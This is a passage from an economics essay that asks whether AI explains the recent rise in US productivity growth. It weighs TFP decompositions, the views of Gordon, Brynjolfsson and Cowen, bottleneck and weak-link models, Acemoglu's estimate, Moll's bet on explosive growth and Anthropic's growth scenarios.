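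The count of hours could also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains that many firms count unauthorised immigrants in the monthly payroll survey but leave them out of unemployment insurance records, which require Social Security numbers. The Bureau uses those records to correct the survey. If the correction removes people who are working, measured hours will be too low and measured productivity too high.

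This error is probably too small to matter much. In February 2026 the Bureau cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The 403,000 jobs it removed are about a quarter of one percent of all payroll jobs, so even if they all existed, productivity growth that year would be only about a quarter of a percentage point lower.

### More capital and harder work

Output per hour depends on utilisation, meaning how hard firms run their people and machines, as well as on capital, skills and total factor productivity (TFP). A restaurant that fills its empty tables sells more meals per hour of work, but only until the tables are full. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco subtract this effect from TFP and treat what remains, adjusted TFP, as technology.

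*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) applies the method to the business sector from early 2023 to mid-2026. The table gives contributions in percentage points a year. The earlier figure for investment and utilisation is approximate because Li describes the present contribution as nearly double it. The row for workers' skills is the remainder.

| Source of growth in output per hour | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
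|---|---|---|
| Investment and utilisation | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Workers' skills and experience | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| Technology (adjusted TFP) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Productivity growth rose by one percentage point, but technology accounted for only about 0.2 points of the increase. In the 1996–2004 boom, by contrast, adjusted TFP grew 2 percent a year.

The most recent year looks worse. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, updated in August 2026, shows adjusted TFP falling 0.4 percent over the year to the second quarter, even though output per hour in business grew about 2 percent. Higher utilisation accounted for 1.5 points of that growth, and more capital and better skills for about 0.9.

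Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 forecast of mass job losses, had already used the series to argue that nothing big was happening. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites growth of just 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. Frey calls this labour productivity, but it appears to be adjusted TFP, since the bank's figures for output per hour were far higher.

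Taken literally, the fall in technology in early 2026 would mean that businesses got worse at making things, which is unlikely. Nobody measures effort directly, so the bank has to infer it, and any error in that estimate enters adjusted TFP with the opposite sign. The series also ends before the very strong third quarter. If AI is still in the early part of a J-curve, measured TFP understates technological progress. Over three and a half years, though, the errors in estimated utilisation should partly cancel, and Li's figures for that period still show little improvement in technology.

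Spending on data centres fits this pattern. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that recent GDP growth may come from building AI infrastructure rather than using AI. That is a fair warning about GDP, but construction also takes hours of work, and imported chips add nothing to GDP, so a building boom doesn't automatically raise output per hour. It can do so by giving each worker more capital, or by keeping firms busy enough to raise utilisation. The gain from extra capital lasts as long as the equipment does, while the gain from higher utilisation ends with the boom.

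Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, made a similar distinction in November 2026. He said the AI build-out was already raising demand and inflation, while productivity gains might come "in the future" (reported in Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

### Is Gordon's forecast failing?

Gordon's forecast of 1.2 percent covers the whole economy, including government, where statisticians record little productivity growth. If the quarter of GDP outside nonfarm business had no productivity growth at all, the 2.3 percent growth in nonfarm business would mean about 1.75 percent for the whole economy. Growth over almost seven years would still be about 50 percent higher than he predicted.

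The forecast is therefore failing so far, but it has 14 years left. If productivity grew as Gordon expected until 2019, it would now have to average between 0.7 and 0.9 percent a year, depending on the measure, for the forecast to come true by 2040. That is only a little below the growth rate of the 2010s. Gordon could also reply that productivity grew at least as fast from 1996 to 2004 as it has since 2020, and then slowed. But his forecast left that period out as an exception, and a second exception within 25 years would make it much harder to treat slow growth as the rule.

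Economists use statistical models that sort the past into periods of high and low growth to judge whether the faster growth will last. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates a 57 percent chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 based on labour productivity, and a 21 percent chance based on adjusted total factor productivity (TFP).

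The bank's researchers then gave the model only the data up to 1997, when the last boom was already under way. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity again gave the more hopeful signal, so a weak signal from TFP doesn't rule out a boom. But the test is not much evidence that one has begun now, because it covered a boom that did happen and not pickups that soon faded. Adjusted TFP also fell in both of the next two quarters.

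Gordon's claim that recent inventions matter less than electricity and plumbing has held up better than the forecast he based on it. Productivity growth has returned to its postwar average, mostly through investment and more intensive use of what firms already had. That pattern fits poorly with a wave of invention comparable to the one before 1970, but also with an economy running out of reasons to invest.

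The other stagnationists thought that slow growth could end. Cowen predicted in 2011 that the stagnation would end within twenty years, so faster growth in the 2020s supports him. Summers thought that weak demand was holding back investment and therefore productivity. Demand has been strong since 2021, and investment and utilisation have risen with it, much as he would have expected.

### Brynjolfsson's harvest

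In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the benefits of AI had become visible. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he used the cut in job growth for 2025 and an estimate of 3.7 percent annualized GDP growth in the fourth quarter to calculate that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He concluded that firms were moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but wrote that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. His consulting firm, Workhelix, stands to benefit if businesses accept his argument.

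Some other economists were persuaded. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas wrote that the revised data showed signs of gains from AI and that Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, now agreed with Brynjolfsson.

The argument shows that productivity grew, but it offers much weaker evidence linking the growth to AI. The Labor Department had reported the same rate, 2.7 percent, for 2024, so growth did not speed up in 2025. The fourth quarter was also weaker than Brynjolfsson had reason to expect. The San Francisco Fed later put business output growth that quarter at 2.2 percent.

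*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors from before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The four economists nevertheless think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

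Syverson also thinks AI can hardly have been the only initial cause of the pickup, because growth accelerated when investment in AI was still tiny relative to the economy. He adds that AI could have started to contribute since then, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts. But growth has not risen as AI has spread. It was 2.7 percent in 2024 and 2025 and 2.4 percent over the latest year, so AI could be contributing more only if whatever started the pickup is now contributing less.

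According to McAfee, Daniel Rock, another co-founder of Workhelix, thinks instead that the present gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too young to affect the national figures. The objection about timing does not apply to this explanation, because Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI. With a delay of about seven years, like the one Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers, investments made around 2016 would also produce gains in the right years. But the explanation still lacks evidence that firms which adopted machine learning early have since pulled ahead of their competitors.

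### Did the industries that use AI speed up?

If AI were raising productivity, growth should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson measures how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compares that change with the share of the sector's firms that use AI. Sectors that use more AI did improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is weak largely because retailing improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retailing, the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically shaky.

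Li's comparison of 2024–25 with 2006–19 is less encouraging. Of the four sectors that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more to growth in the later period.

More recent figures for the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, are striking. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. But the sector has long grown fast, at an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the unusual part is about 6 points. The sector has 1.8 percent of American jobs. Weighted by jobs, the extra growth adds

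0.018 × (13.7 − 7.7) ≈ 0.1 percentage points

to national productivity growth. Weighting by output would be fairer to such a productive sector. It produces roughly 5 or 6 percent of GDP, which raises the figure to about 0.3 points. That would be a substantial part of the pickup, if all of it came from AI and if it lasted more than a year. Some of it may simply be the sale of AI services, since data centres belong to the sector.

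The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so its effect on productivity can't be looked up. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, tries to estimate it indirectly. The paper's main model finds that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. The choice of date is bound to matter a lot because AI spread within three or four years.

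Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy in early 2026, but gains of about 30 percent in two uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*. The two findings are compatible. If the two uses took up 2 percent of all working hours, a 30 percent gain would free a little under half a percent of those hours. Spread over three years, that is about 0.15 percentage points a year, which would be too small to distinguish from revisions to the data.

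AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason productivity has grown faster since 2020. It came too late to start the pickup, and technology as the San Francisco economists measure it has hardly improved. AI has probably added something since about 2025, through investment in data centres and gains in a few industries, but economists can't yet distinguish a contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point from none in the data. Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise productivity growth, and he may well win his bet largely for other reasons.

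## Could bottlenecks keep growth slow even if AI keeps improving?

In the 2010s Gordon and Cowen argued that growth had slowed because rich countries had used up their best opportunities. Economists who expect slow growth today more often accept that AI will bring plenty of new ideas, but argue that bottlenecks will limit growth. A bottleneck is a task that production requires, that has no close substitute and that improves slowly. If enough of these remain, machines can become extremely good at everything else without raising total output much. Gordon came close to this argument in 2018, when he pointed out that digital technology had done little for construction or health care.

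### Cost disease and slow institutions

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why concerts and plays kept getting more expensive. A string quartet still needs four players, but their pay has to rise with pay in other jobs or they will leave, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same effect, which economists call cost disease, raises the relative price of teaching, nursing and other work in which productivity grows slowly, so these sectors take a rising share of spending.

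Cost disease can slow growth even if invention never slows. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half teach, and people always buy the two in the same proportion. Productivity grows 4 percent a year in factories and not at all in schools, so overall growth starts at 2 percent. After 35 years, each factory worker makes about four times as much, so only a fifth of workers are still needed in factories, and overall growth has dropped to 0.8 percent. Faster progress makes the slowdown come sooner. If factory productivity grew 40 percent a year, overall growth would start near 20 percent but fall to little more than 2 percent within about eight years.

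In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) gives cost disease as his first reason. Government and the sectors it subsidises already make up a large part of GDP, and he expects them to use AI slowly and badly. As AI makes other things cheaper, he argues, these sectors will account for even more of the economy.

Cowen also expects people to slow down processes that AI has otherwise made faster. If AI finds ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how many the Food and Drug Administration approves. He is right about the number, but companies could submit the best of a much larger set of candidates, and fewer trials would fail. Slow approval therefore limits the number of drugs that reach patients each year much more than their quality.

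Cowen takes a more extreme version of the bottleneck argument from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time, all ten go right only 35 percent of the time. If machines do five of the steps perfectly, the figure rises to 59 percent, and no further improvement in those machines can raise it. He thinks people will soon be the worst performers in most teams, so extra machine intelligence will largely go to waste.

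He also cites the finding that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. But that finding compares people who all work at about the same speed, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding millions of much faster workers. His historical evidence is better: electricity spread slowly, and American growth has long been steady, although he admits he cannot model that steadiness. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, and he calls his forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year "very much a guess".

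### How much can a bottleneck hold back?

Whether bottlenecks keep growth slow depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people and firms switch to tasks that become cheaper. At zero, they use all tasks in fixed proportions. At 1, they buy just enough more of a cheaper task to keep its share of spending the same.

Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for half of all spending, and their price falls to zero. If the workers who used to do these tasks move to the other half, output is multiplied by

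(share of spending not automated)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. (The Ramsey rule used the same letter for something else.) In fixed proportions, twice as many people now do the remaining tasks, the free tasks keep pace at no cost, and output doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, the free tasks can also partly replace the others, so output quadruples. At 1 or more there is no limit. The table spreads the gain evenly over twenty years and adds the case in which the displaced workers do not move.

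| Elasticity | Output if workers move | Extra growth, points a year | Output if workers stay | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | 3.5 | no change | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 4.4 | 1.2 times | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 7.2 | 2 times | 3.5 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Davidson and Benjamin Jones used the version in which workers stay, which is why they needed a higher elasticity to get a fourfold gain.

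The gain from automation can be large even when bottlenecks keep it finite. Even if the economy had to use its inputs in fixed proportions, automating half of it over twenty years would add seven times the half point of annual growth that Cowen expects, provided the displaced workers found other jobs. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI would add that half point a year if it made 5 percent of the economy free over twenty years. His forecast therefore depends mostly on slow adoption. If AI spread quickly through the half of the economy that he thinks can change, growth would be much faster than he predicts, at least until that half was automated.

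### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones developed the argument that bottlenecks could keep growth slow in "AI and Our Economic Future", published in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones calls bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Bottlenecks like this help explain why people are not 100 million times as productive as in the 1970s, even though they have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks.

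In slides from May 2026, Jones applies this to software, which makes up 2 percent of GDP. An infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Conversable Economist reports a larger example from the essay, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. In the table above, a gain that small corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2 with displaced workers not moving into other work. The example is cautious, since people who lost office jobs would presumably find other work within twenty years.

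The formal model behind the essay comes from a working paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which divides production into many tasks. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper, but one task cannot easily replace another. Firms automate a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown very little since then.

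They then run the model forward, with automation helping researchers to find ideas that allow further automation. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5 percent a year or more in every version. But the acceleration starts very slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be with steady growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060. That is an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year up to 2040 and about 0.7 a year over the following twenty years. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep a few tasks for ever.

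These figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks firms had automated in each period, and they warn that better data could change the results. In this simulation, they also assume that future automation continues the historical pattern.

Jones has also simulated a faster case, in which all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have. Growth then reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). His slower simulation, which also includes weak links, produces 4 percent more output in 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to their views on weak links, but Jones's simulations suggest that their assumptions about the speed of automation matter at least as much.

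### Acemoglu's calculation, term by term

Acemoglu reached his small number in 2024 by a shorter route. He used a result called Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task gets slightly cheaper, productivity rises by the cost saving times the task's share of the economy. For AI this gives

gain in TFP = share of GDP in tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the cost

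In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's. The last column of the table shows how changing each input alone would affect Acemoglu's answer.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's answer with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can do | 20 percent | 60 percent | 2.0 percent |
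| Share of those worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of work that AI actually takes over, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. The difference between these shares accounts for most of the tenfold gap between their answers. They disagree much less about how much money AI saves on each task.

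AI has improved so much since 2024 that 20 percent looks low as an estimate of the share of tasks it can do, at least for a ten-year forecast. The share worth automating is harder to judge, because firms may find that a capable system still costs too much to install and supervise. Even the higher estimate of AI's contribution to growth is less than 0.7 percentage points a year.

The formula also omits several ways in which AI could raise growth, such as new products and faster research. It is accurate only for small changes, because it keeps each task's weight in the economy fixed. If AI made half of the economy free, the formula would give a gain of 50 percent, but output would at least double once workers had moved to the other half. Acemoglu's method suits his view that AI will have little effect in the next decade, but economists can't use it to test whether the effect will be large.

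### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas, who think that AI's capabilities are already exploding, accept that growth theory allows an explosion in output too. Even a slightly extended version of the Solow model that undergraduates learn can produce one if machines replace labour. But they argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years would require five things to be true together:

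- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition about spending is another case of cost disease. As some things become nearly free, people may spend a shrinking share of their income on them and want more of what only a person can provide, or of things limited by scarce physical inputs. The condition about buyers resembles Summers's worry that households may save more than firms want to invest. Cyberattacks matter more in an economy with weak links because, as Jones points out, an attacker needs to damage only one essential link, so the harm from AI could arrive sooner than the benefits.

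These conditions are closely related, so they are more likely to all hold than a list of them suggests. If AI automated most work within ten years, it would probably have automated much of research too. The condition about research also isn't necessary for a short burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that rapid automation of existing work could be enough for several years, though growth would probably need faster research to stay that high.

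Moll and Imas also recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would require growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would require 16.6 percent. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, although few people have reliable intuitions about either level of income.

In August 2026 Moll bet $40,000 on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession will not count. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho, so both sides break even on average if the probability of such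 growth is 20 percent. Alex Tabarrok sides with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

The bet shows that both sides are serious, but its result will only partly test the argument. Someone who saw a 15 percent chance of such growth, an extraordinarily high figure by the standards of the 2018 survey, should still take Moll's side. Moll would also win if growth rose to 12 percent a year and stayed there, even though his economic argument would have failed.

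### What would growth of 15 percent take?

Moll would lose the bet in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published at Anthropic a month later, in which GDP growth reaches 16.6 percent at the start of 2030 (15.4 percent as a change in logarithms). All three of their scenarios use the same model, which includes bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how quickly firms use it and what happens to the workers it replaces.

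| Assumption or result | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
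| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP compared with no AI | 0.7 percent higher | 3.1 percent higher | 13.4 percent higher |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | 2.3 percent higher | 13.8 percent higher | 56.3 percent higher |

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and that people used it for about 10 percent of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. The extreme scenario therefore requires that share to grow twentyfold in three and a half years. Peter McCrory, one of the five economists, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

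The increase in capital is the hardest part of the extreme scenario to believe. Without AI, the economy in the model has capital worth 3.5 years of output. A stock 56 percent larger means extra capital worth about two years of output, so investors would have to put in more than half of GDP every year until 2030, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two and finance from around the world. Falling chip prices would also reduce the cost. But with less capital, growth in 2030 would be well below 15 percent.

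The scenario also assumes that there will be buyers for the extra output, which is one of Moll and Imas's conditions. Weak demand cannot reduce output in the model. In 2030, labour gets 45 percent of a GDP that is a third larger than it would be without AI, so total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire increase.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* suggests that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme case. The model represents this self-improvement only through the productivity gain it assumes for each task. Faster research adds little by 2030, partly because research budgets grow only as fast as GDP. A reader who expects AI to transform research much sooner would find the scenario too cautious on this point.

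### Can AI remove the bottlenecks?

People who expect a takeoff reply that AI can work on the bottlenecks. Jones's own slides describe how this might happen. AI first automates cognitive work, including research, and then uses the resulting ideas to design better chips and robots, which automate physical work. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest run.

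Growth may speed up before AI removes every bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though 30 percent growth requires automating between 50 and 70 percent. The result depends on how easily tasks can replace one another, but the simple formula shows that growth this fast is possible. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of the economy free doubles output, which is enough for 20 percent annual growth for just under four years. If the same change took thirty years, it would add only about 2.4 points a year. Epoch AI and Jones can therefore agree that bottlenecks exist and still disagree widely about growth.

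Another reply is that new firms can bypass slow ones. A company built around AI does not have to persuade an existing body, such as a university's faculty senate, to adopt it. If such companies began with 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have about a third of it after five years. This reply is strong where customers can easily switch, as in software, advertising or accounting, but much weaker in hospitals, schools and government, where newcomers need licences or public money. Competition can also take a long time, as it did in retailing, where online shops needed two decades to win about a tenth of American retail sales.

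Automated research could speed up both robots and new firms by making robots cheaper and helping firms find ways to avoid the remaining human steps. Jones and Tonetti already include much of this feedback, and growth in their baseline still accelerates slowly because research has its own weak links, such as the need for someone to run clinical trials or build prototypes. Proponents of a takeoff can fairly object that the baseline's pace is based on seventy years in which people did the research, but there is not yet a comparable record of research by machines to provide a better estimate.

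Growth of more than 10 percent a year is at least physically possible. Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that countries catching up with richer ones have often achieved it. This weakens Benjamin Jones's objection that firms could not replace their equipment fast enough, since catching up also involves building factories, roads and power stations quickly. But those countries were mostly copying technology that already worked, and they had customers and experts abroad to help them.

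People also disagree about how many obstacles AI has met so far. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks do not seem to exist in practice. Carollo and colleagues agree that adoption is growing rapidly, but find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Both can be right, because use that starts near zero can grow fast and still be low.

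### Measurements that would tell the views apart

GDP growth is a poor test of AI's effect on productivity for the next few years, because investment in AI raises demand before AI raises productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices. The direct effect is small because the country imports most of the equipment. These estimates exclude any productivity gain, for which Furman sees only small and debatable signs. Output per hour and TFP are better measures, but in the modest scenario AI adds so little to them by 2030 that the effect would be hard to distinguish from zero.

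Economists should learn more, and sooner, from the amount of work that AI does. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI use follows an S-shaped curve. Given their starting values, AI would do about 2.2 percent of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Economists would need a better measure than the current one, which combines records of how people use Claude with a survey of firms and some guesswork. But a figure near 2 percent in 2028 would make 15 percent growth by 2030 very unlikely.

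A high figure would show that AI was spreading but not how much bottlenecks limited the gain. To measure that, economists need to estimate the elasticity between tasks, and they could start with fields where AI has already cut costs. Suppose the cost of producing software falls by half. If software's share of GDP drops from 2 percent to 1 percent, people are using it in almost fixed proportions with everything else. A drop to 1.4 percent implies an elasticity of about 0.5, and no change implies an elasticity of 1. The price of using AI itself has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis listed in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. But spending on AI is harder to interpret than spending on software, because it also rises whenever AI takes over a new task.

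Cowen's argument is easiest to test in the sectors where he expects AI to help least. If he is right, productivity should stay flat in hospitals, schools and government while it rises in software and finance. AI should also find many more promising drugs without much increase in the number that reach patients. Faster growth in the information sector alone would be consistent with his argument, but a clear improvement in construction or health care would be evidence against it.

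Wages could show whether robots are removing the physical bottlenecks. As long as machines are much better at office work than at manual work, pay for electricians and nurses should rise relative to pay for analysts and programmers. If robots become cheap enough to do the manual jobs, relative pay for those jobs should start to fall while output grows faster. But if relative pay falls and output does not increase, the more likely explanation is that displaced office workers are crowding into manual jobs.
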